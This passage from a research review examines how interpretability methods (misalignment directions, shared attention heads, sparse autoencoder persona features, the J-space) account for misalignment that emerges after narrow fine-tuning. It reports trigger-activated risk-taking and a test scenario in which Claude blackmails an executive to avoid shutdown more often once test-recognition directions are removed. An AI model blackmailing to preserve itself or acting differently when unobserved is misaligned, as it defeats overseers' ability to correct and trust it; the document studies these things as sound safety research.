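They also found that the advice datasets may have less in common than raw cosines suggest. The financial and sports directions had a cosine of 0.57, but this fell to 0.04 after the researchers rescaled the activations to vary equally in every direction. The highest rescaled cosine between any two datasets was 0.27, for code and medical advice. Repeated training runs on the code data gave directions with cosines of 0.75 to 0.84, so randomness in training doesn't explain such low values. The raw cosine still matters for deletion, which acts on the original activations.

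Two papers from 2026 show that deleting the direction found by training on insecure code does not suppress misalignment caused by training on medical advice. Neither paper refutes the original claim for models trained on similar kinds of advice.

### The shared attention heads

Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, asked whether models with similar misalignment directions use the same parts of the network. They fine-tuned three copies of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with rank-32 adapters, on medical, financial and sports advice. For each copy, they computed a misalignment direction from 50 pairs of aligned and misaligned replies. They copied the output of one attention head at a time from the fine-tuned model into the original and measured how far this moved the activation at layer 23 towards that direction.

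Haseeb and Tahir ranked 368 heads in this way, and three appeared in the top five for all three copies. If the top fives were chosen at random, even one such match would occur only about once in a thousand tries. But the copies started from the same weights, and some heads may have a large effect on layer 23 after any fine-tuning. Haseeb and Tahir also trained a copy on good medical advice, but they don't report a ranking of its heads.

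Next, as each misaligned model wrote replies, they replaced the outputs of its top five heads with those of the original model. As a control, they did the same with ten random sets of five heads from the same layers.

| Training data | No replacement | Top five heads replaced | Random heads replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial advice | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
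| Sports advice | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

The heads clearly contribute to the misalignment, especially in the financial and sports models, and the replies stayed coherent. The remaining misalignment must come through other parts of the network. Each figure in the first two columns comes from 144 replies to only nine prompts.

Haseeb and Tahir also moved the outputs of the three shared heads from one misaligned model to another. On fixed replies, the transplanted outputs restored between 59% and 119% of the effect that the recipient's own heads had on its preference for misaligned text. The heads are therefore partly interchangeable between these models. The signal could still have more than one dimension, because a head can write along many directions. The study didn't include a model trained on insecure code, the case where the shared direction failed in the other tests.

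### Style and topic in the direction

A difference of means includes everything that differs on average between the two sets of replies. If misaligned replies are shorter, blunter or more often about money, the direction will partly represent those properties. Haseeb and Tahir acknowledge that their directions may reflect content or style. Their method also makes the three directions more alike, because all three models read the same 50 pairs of replies, which the medical model had written.

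Format seems to affect Li and colleagues' cosines a great deal. The direction from medical advice was closer to the one from aesthetic tastes (0.80) than to the one from the same advice written as code (0.46). One possible reason is that models trained on code sometimes answer ordinary questions in code, so part of their direction may separate code from prose. But format also affected how misaligned the models became, since rewriting advice and tastes as code, or insecure code as advice, reduced misalignment by 52.5% on average.

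Nadaf gave Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct the same replies after describing the speaker as either dangerously reckless or carefully cautious. Any differences in activations therefore had to come from the descriptions, not the wording of the replies. Nadaf summarised these differences with a four-dimensional subspace for each of four subjects: medicine, finance, sports and code. Pairs of these subspaces overlapped by 51% on average, compared with less than 0.1% for random ones. The part common to all four overlapped by 18% with an equivalent subspace for writing style and by 10% with one for topic. The model therefore seems to represent a reckless speaker separately from most of the style and topic differences Nadaf tested.

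Code belongs to this shared structure, even though transfers between code and medical models failed. The two findings may be compatible, because Nadaf measured how the original model represents a speaker described as reckless, while Li and colleagues measured what fine-tuning on insecure code changed. A model could represent reckless speakers the same way in code and medicine even if training on insecure code moves its activations along a different direction.

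### Low-dimensional triggers and low-dimensional computations

A rank-one adapter adds a fixed vector, scaled by a single number s(a·x), at each token. That number can't encode the content of a reply about electrocution or a scheme for quick cash, so the rest of the network has to supply it, using weights from the original training.

Suppose a model stores harmful advice on ten subjects along ten perpendicular directions, and a late layer uses this advice only if the activation's component along an eleventh direction, b, is above 3. Normally that component is zero. An adapter that adds 5 units along b makes the model give harmful advice on all ten subjects, and removing the component along b stops it. A probe along b detects perfectly whether the model is misaligned, but it can't identify which harmful advice the model will give, because that information lies along the other ten directions.

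Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, found this kind of division in related experiments on Gemma 3 12B. In one, they trained the model to choose risky options, and it then described itself as risk-seeking, although no training example had included such a description. The rank-64 adapter they trained in a single layer could write along 64 directions, but its outputs lay almost along one line, both on training examples and on an unrelated passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. Replacing the adapter with a constant vector worked about as well. The researchers suggest that training finds a direction for a concept the model already has, and that existing circuits then produce the effects on behaviour.

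In a second experiment, the model learned to take risks only when a trigger phrase appeared in the prompt. Adding the same vector at the last token, whether or not the phrase was present, was enough to produce this behaviour. When Wang and colleagues restored the original model's attention queries, which determine what the last token attends to, the phrase no longer had this effect. The vector had apparently changed what the last token attended to in the prompt, and the later layers used that information to trigger the risk-taking.

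On tasks where the model had to identify a mathematical function, separate training runs produced vectors that pointed in quite different directions but had the same effect. Low cosines between misalignment directions could therefore also mean that several directions trigger the same computation.

An adapter that writes in one fixed direction can still affect behaviour more on some prompts than on others. Li and colleagues found that misalignment declined as prompts became less like the training data, with an average correlation of −0.73 between misalignment and distance from that data. They averaged over groups of prompts and chose the layer with the strongest correlation, which makes the relationship look stronger than it is for single prompts. A rank-one adapter could produce this pattern if a·x is large for prompts that resemble its training data and small for others.

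The share of variance in a few components doesn't show how many dimensions the computation uses. *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents* (2026) reports that ten components contain 60–70% of the variance in activations for misaligned replies, and concludes that misalignment is low-dimensional. But as with over-refusal, those components may mostly reflect differences between the replies other than misalignment.

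Deleting a direction while the model generates text tests more directly whether the behaviour depends on it. Deleting Nadaf's subspace removed about a third of the misalignment in an already fine-tuned model, and deleting Drake and Eberstadt's persona direction removed about half. The rest could come through other directions, or the estimated directions could be slightly off. For example, deleting an estimated direction that has a cosine similarity of 0.9 with the true one leaves 44% of the push.

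Nadaf got a much larger effect by deleting the subspace throughout fine-tuning. Misaligned replies fell from 27.7% to zero, while deleting a random subspace of the same size left them at 27.5%. But the model also no longer gave the kind of bad advice it was trained on, so the deletion may have prevented it from learning to play a reckless adviser at all.

Pushing a model away from the persona direction during training can make it more misaligned. When Drake and Eberstadt did this to a 7-billion-parameter model while it trained on bad medical advice, misalignment rose from 24% to 50%. Random pushes of the same size didn't raise it. Drake and Eberstadt think training compensated by strengthening the tendency that the push opposed.

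## Whether sparse autoencoder features isolate behaviour

Researchers used labels or examples of a specific behaviour to find most of the directions described so far. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) instead learns a large dictionary of directions, called features, before anyone chooses a behaviour to study. If each feature matched one concept, a few features might account for a behaviour.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

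An SAE has an encoder, which turns an activation x into a long list of feature strengths z, and a decoder, which turns that list into an approximation x̂ of the original activation:

z = ReLU(Ex + e)

x̂ = Dz + d.

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training sets the matrices E and D and the constants e and d. Each column of D is the direction of one feature, usually of length one, so x̂ is a weighted sum of feature directions plus a constant.

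There are usually far more features than neurons, in line with the idea of superposition, and many different combinations of them could add up to the same activation. Training therefore favours combinations with few active features, by minimising

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + …).

The training loss of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a reconstruction loss plus a sparsity penalty. If an activation lies s units along a single feature and the SAE gives that feature a strength of z, the loss is (s − z)² + λz, which is smallest at z = s − λ/2. The penalty therefore weakens every feature and removes those with a strength below λ/2. A top-k SAE has no such penalty and keeps the k largest strengths for each token.

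A behaviour is sparse in this basis if a few features are enough to read it or to change it. The number of features active on one input can be much smaller than the number needed across all inputs. Suppose ten topics each have their own truth direction, as cities and arithmetic did in the first section, and the SAE has one truth feature per topic. A probe on the features then needs all ten to cover every topic, even though each statement involves only one of them. A single direction in the activations could still work for all ten topics.

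Even a signal confined to one direction may not match any single feature. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) proves this for top-k SAEs when every activation is a multiple of one direction v. Two features at an angle of θ on either side of v can reconstruct the activation perfectly, because their components perpendicular to v cancel. When θ is 80 degrees, each feature has a cosine of 0.17 with v. Deleting one of them removes half the signal and leaves an error perpendicular to v that is 2.8 times as long as the original signal. A second SAE could reconstruct the activations equally well with a different pair of features, whose cosines with the first pair are 0.03.

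A sparsity penalty would discourage this arrangement, because the two features need a total strength 1/cos θ times that of a single feature along v. A top-k rule limits only the number of active features, so it does not penalise the extra strength. But in real activations, using two features instead of one leaves one fewer of the k places for other features, which gives the single feature some advantage in a top-k SAE.

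### Probes on features

An SAE calculates its features from the activation, so they can't contain information that the activation lacks. They could still help a probe by making the right pattern easier to find when training data are scarce or unreliable. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) tested this on 113 yes-or-no classification datasets, with tasks such as deciding whether a headline had been on the front page or whether an athlete played basketball.

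All the probes used activations at the last token in layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B. For each dataset, the sparse autoencoder (SAE) probes were logistic regressions on the 16 or 128 SAE features whose average strength differed most between the two classes. The alternatives were five kinds of probe on ordinary activations, including logistic regression and a small neural network. The best probe for each dataset was selected on validation data, once with SAE probes among the options and once without, and the two selected probes were compared on test data.

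With plenty of balanced training data, the validation step picked an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and the average AUROC fell slightly as a result. SAE probes gave no meaningful average improvement with as few as two training examples or with only 5% of examples in one class. With up to half the training labels flipped, the SAE probe did no better than logistic regression. Probes on 128 features did better than probes on 16, so the top few features usually miss some usable information.

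Logistic regression also generalised better on eight datasets with altered test examples. In one task, detecting the phrase "living room" in a sentence, a single feature had an AUROC of 0.99 in English but 0.64 after translation into French, and it wasn't active on the French phrase at all. What people think of as one concept can therefore be split between features by language.

Trenton Bricken and colleagues reported a slight advantage for SAE probes that used each feature's highest activation across all tokens. Kantamneni and colleagues later found that this advantage depended on the baseline used for comparison.

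| Comparison | Datasets on which the SAE probe won |
|---|---|
| Both probes read the last token | 2.2% |
| SAE probe reads all tokens, ordinary probe reads the last | 19.6% |
| Each side uses the better of its last-token and all-token probes | 8.7% |

The ordinary all-token probe learns which tokens to give more weight. Gallifant and colleagues reported in 2025 that SAE probes beat ordinary ones on safety-related datasets, but their ordinary probes read only one token. Their SAE probes also used every feature in the SAE, so the result isn't evidence that a few features are enough.

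A single feature for ungrammatical text appeared to succeed on CoLA, a dataset of sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical. The majority vote of three language models disagreed with 25% of the labels. On those sentences, the feature matched the vote far more often than logistic regression did.

But on disputed sentences, matching the vote means contradicting the original label. A probe that reproduced every original label would score 0%, while random guessing would score about 50%. The feature and logistic regression were about equally accurate on the full test set, so the feature must have done worse on the undisputed sentences. Its success on the disputed ones is therefore weak evidence that it represents grammar better than logistic regression does. Logistic regression also helped to identify mislabelled sentences.

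These results show that the SAEs available at the time offered little practical advantage for probing, but they don't show that the concepts are spread out in the model. Kantamneni and colleagues acknowledge that even a perfect dictionary of the model's concepts might improve probes only slightly. Newer SAE designs did a little better than older ones, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

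### Persona features and emergent misalignment

The case for SAE features is stronger in steering. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) looked for features behind the broad misbehaviour that follows narrow fine-tuning. They trained an SAE with 2.1 million features on the middle layer of GPT-4o's base model, allowing 64 active features per token.

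Researchers ran GPT-4o on 44 prompts before and after fine-tuning it on bad advice or insecure code, then ranked the sparse autoencoder features by how much their average activation had increased. They steered the original model with each of the top 1,000 features and kept the 40 that produced the most misalignment. For each of these, they looked for the strongest steering that left no more than 10% of replies incoherent. This left ten features that strongly controlled misalignment.

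The most effective feature, called "toxic persona", is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding its direction to the original GPT-4o's activations made the model misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. Several of the other features respond to sarcasm or satire.

The average increase in the toxic persona feature's activation also perfectly separated misaligned models from aligned ones among those fine-tuned on synthetic advice and code. The feature's activation rose when only 5% of the training data was bad, while the misalignment score stayed at zero until the bad share reached between 25% and 75%, depending on the subject.

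Finding ten features out of 2.1 million that steer misalignment doesn't show that misalignment depends on only ten. The researchers selected these features because steering with them worked, and steering tests a feature's direction, whether or not the feature is normally active. Any direction that overlaps enough with one that affects misalignment could have the same effect, as in the refusal experiments. Several of the sarcasm features point in similar directions, so the ten are not ten separate mechanisms. Subtracting a fixed amount can also push an activation past zero, which is a stronger intervention than removing the feature.

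Steering with different features changed behaviour in different ways. The toxic persona feature produced more illegal recommendations but not more factual errors, whereas a satire feature did produce factual errors. No fine-tuned model's pattern of misbehaviour matched that of a single feature. Models trained on obviously bad advice activated the satire features more, and those trained on subtly bad advice activated a feature for understatement. One feature can evidently trigger misalignment, but several are needed to describe how the models differ.

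Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open-weight models. Steering an aligned model with a single feature produced misaligned replies up to 62% of the time, and steering could also return misaligned models to nearly their original misalignment rates. The result therefore isn't specific to GPT-4o or OpenAI's SAE.

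Finding such features is harder without knowing which behaviour to look for. When Wang and colleagues ranked features using only the fine-tuning data, the toxic persona feature came 58th, and the three main sarcasm features were also in the top 100. Two of the ten features fell outside the top 1,000. Someone would still have to recognise the important features among many harmless changes.

### What reconstruction leaves out

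An SAE's reconstruction is never perfect, and the error x − x̂ may contain information that affects behaviour. The usual measure of quality is the share of the activations' variance that the reconstruction explains. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), for example, reports 99.78% for an image model and concludes that the SAE preserves most of the information.

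An SAE can explain nearly all the variance in a network's activations and still lose information that matters for behaviour. In the 4,096-neuron example with 50 other sources of variation, truth accounted for about 0.2% of the variance, yet a probe could read it with 99.9% accuracy. An SAE could explain 99.78% of that variance and lose the truth signal completely. Training an SAE to minimise reconstruction loss favours preserving large variations, which needn't be the ones that matter for behaviour.

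*Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (2026) provides some evidence of this mismatch. It compares six SAEs at the same point in Gemma-3 1B on three simple behaviours, including copying text and making verbs agree with their subjects, and measures how well the separate effects of features predict their combined effect on the model's behaviour. The share of variance an SAE failed to explain was almost unrelated to errors in the predicted sign of the effect (correlations between −0.11 and −0.01). A poor fit between separate and combined effects was more strongly correlated with these errors (0.27 to 0.43).

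Features can also interact, so testing them one at a time can miss part of what a group of features does. In a steering test on exam questions, predictions that added up the features' separate effects left a residual of 0.64, where zero would be a perfect fit. Allowing for interactions between pairs lowered the residual to 0.39.

Neither result shows how much behaviour-relevant information is in the reconstruction error. A direct test would train a probe on the error, or replace activations with their reconstructions and measure which behaviours change. Kantamneni and colleagues' probes can't answer this question, because they might have failed through lost information or a poor choice of features.

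### The J-space

In 2026, researchers at Anthropic split activations in a different way and tested both parts. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* calls one part the J-space, a set of representations defined by their effect on the words a model might produce. Most of the experiments used Claude Sonnet 4.5.

For each layer ℓ, the researchers calculated how a small change to an activation at token t would change the final-layer activation at the same token or a later one, t′. They averaged these effects over tokens and 1,000 prompts:

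J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t.

Here h is the activation, and J_ℓ is a matrix of derivatives. Multiplying J_ℓ by the matrix that turns final activations into token scores gives one direction for every token in the vocabulary. For example, pushing the activation along the "spider" direction makes the model more likely, on average across contexts, to produce "spider" now or later.

The J-space consists of all activations formed by adding a few of these directions, usually at most 25, with weights of zero or more. The vocabulary has more tokens than an activation has dimensions, so all the directions together may span the whole activation space. The J-space is therefore sparse but not a low-dimensional subspace.

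The J-space part of an activation never accounted for more than 10% of the variance. It had meaningful content mainly in the middle layers, where about 25 directions were typically active at once. Only a small fraction of sparse autoencoder features aligned with the J-space, and the others mostly represented syntax and other low-level information.

To test whether the small J-space component of a concept's representation affects the model's answers, the researchers separated it from the rest of the representation. In one test, the model chose an item from a category, such as a sport, and then named it. In the other, it answered a question that required an unstated inference. For example, to give the number of legs on the animal that spins webs, it had to infer that the animal is a spider. In both tests, the researchers swapped one concept for another and counted how often the answer changed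 to match.

| Part swapped | Naming an item | Two-step question |
|---|---|---|
| Token directions themselves | 88% | 60% |
| J-space component of the concept | 59% | 61% |
| Remainder | 5% | 28% |
| Remainder, with the J-space held fixed | 0% | 6% |

In the naming test, a swap counted as successful if the new item was among the model's five most likely answers. For two-step questions, it had to be the most likely answer. The J-space component contained only 6–7% of the concept's variance in the naming test and 10–15% in the two-step test.

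The naming result follows partly from the definition, because the researchers chose the directions for their effect on words. The two-step result is more informative, since the model never had to write "spider". The last row suggests that the remainder has most of its effect through later layers, which use it to put the concept back into the J-space. A probe based on a difference of means would rely mostly on the remainder, so the part easiest to read can differ from the part that controls the answer.

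Not every behaviour depends on the J-space. When the model read a Spanish passage, replacing "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space made it identify the passage as French and name a French author. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and detected when a French sentence interrupted it. Information about the language must also be available outside the J-space.

Removing the ten most active token directions at each token had a similarly uneven effect. When this was done across the widest range of layers, accuracy on two-step questions dropped to almost zero, while scores on sentiment, grammar and multiple-choice knowledge questions hardly changed. Translation, summarisation and poetry became much worse. Performance on TriviaQA trivia questions also fell sharply, although Anthropic's summary says that recalling simple facts doesn't involve the J-space. Choosing a fact from a list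 may depend less on the J-space than producing one.

In another scenario, Claude could blackmail an executive to avoid being shut down. The researchers removed about 30 token directions related to recognising a test, such as "fake" and "fictional". The share of replies in which the model said the situation was a test fell from 71% to 3%, and blackmail attempts rose from 0 to 13 out of 180. This suggests that recognising the test helped prevent blackmail, although the model still declined in most cases.

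The J-space can miss concepts with no single-token name, and the researchers warn that a well-practised harmful behaviour might bypass it. What appears in the J-space also depends on the task, which complicates monitoring. When the model had to keep lines of text to a certain length, it used the character count without any number appearing in the J-space. Numbers appeared there only when the model had to report the count or reason about it.
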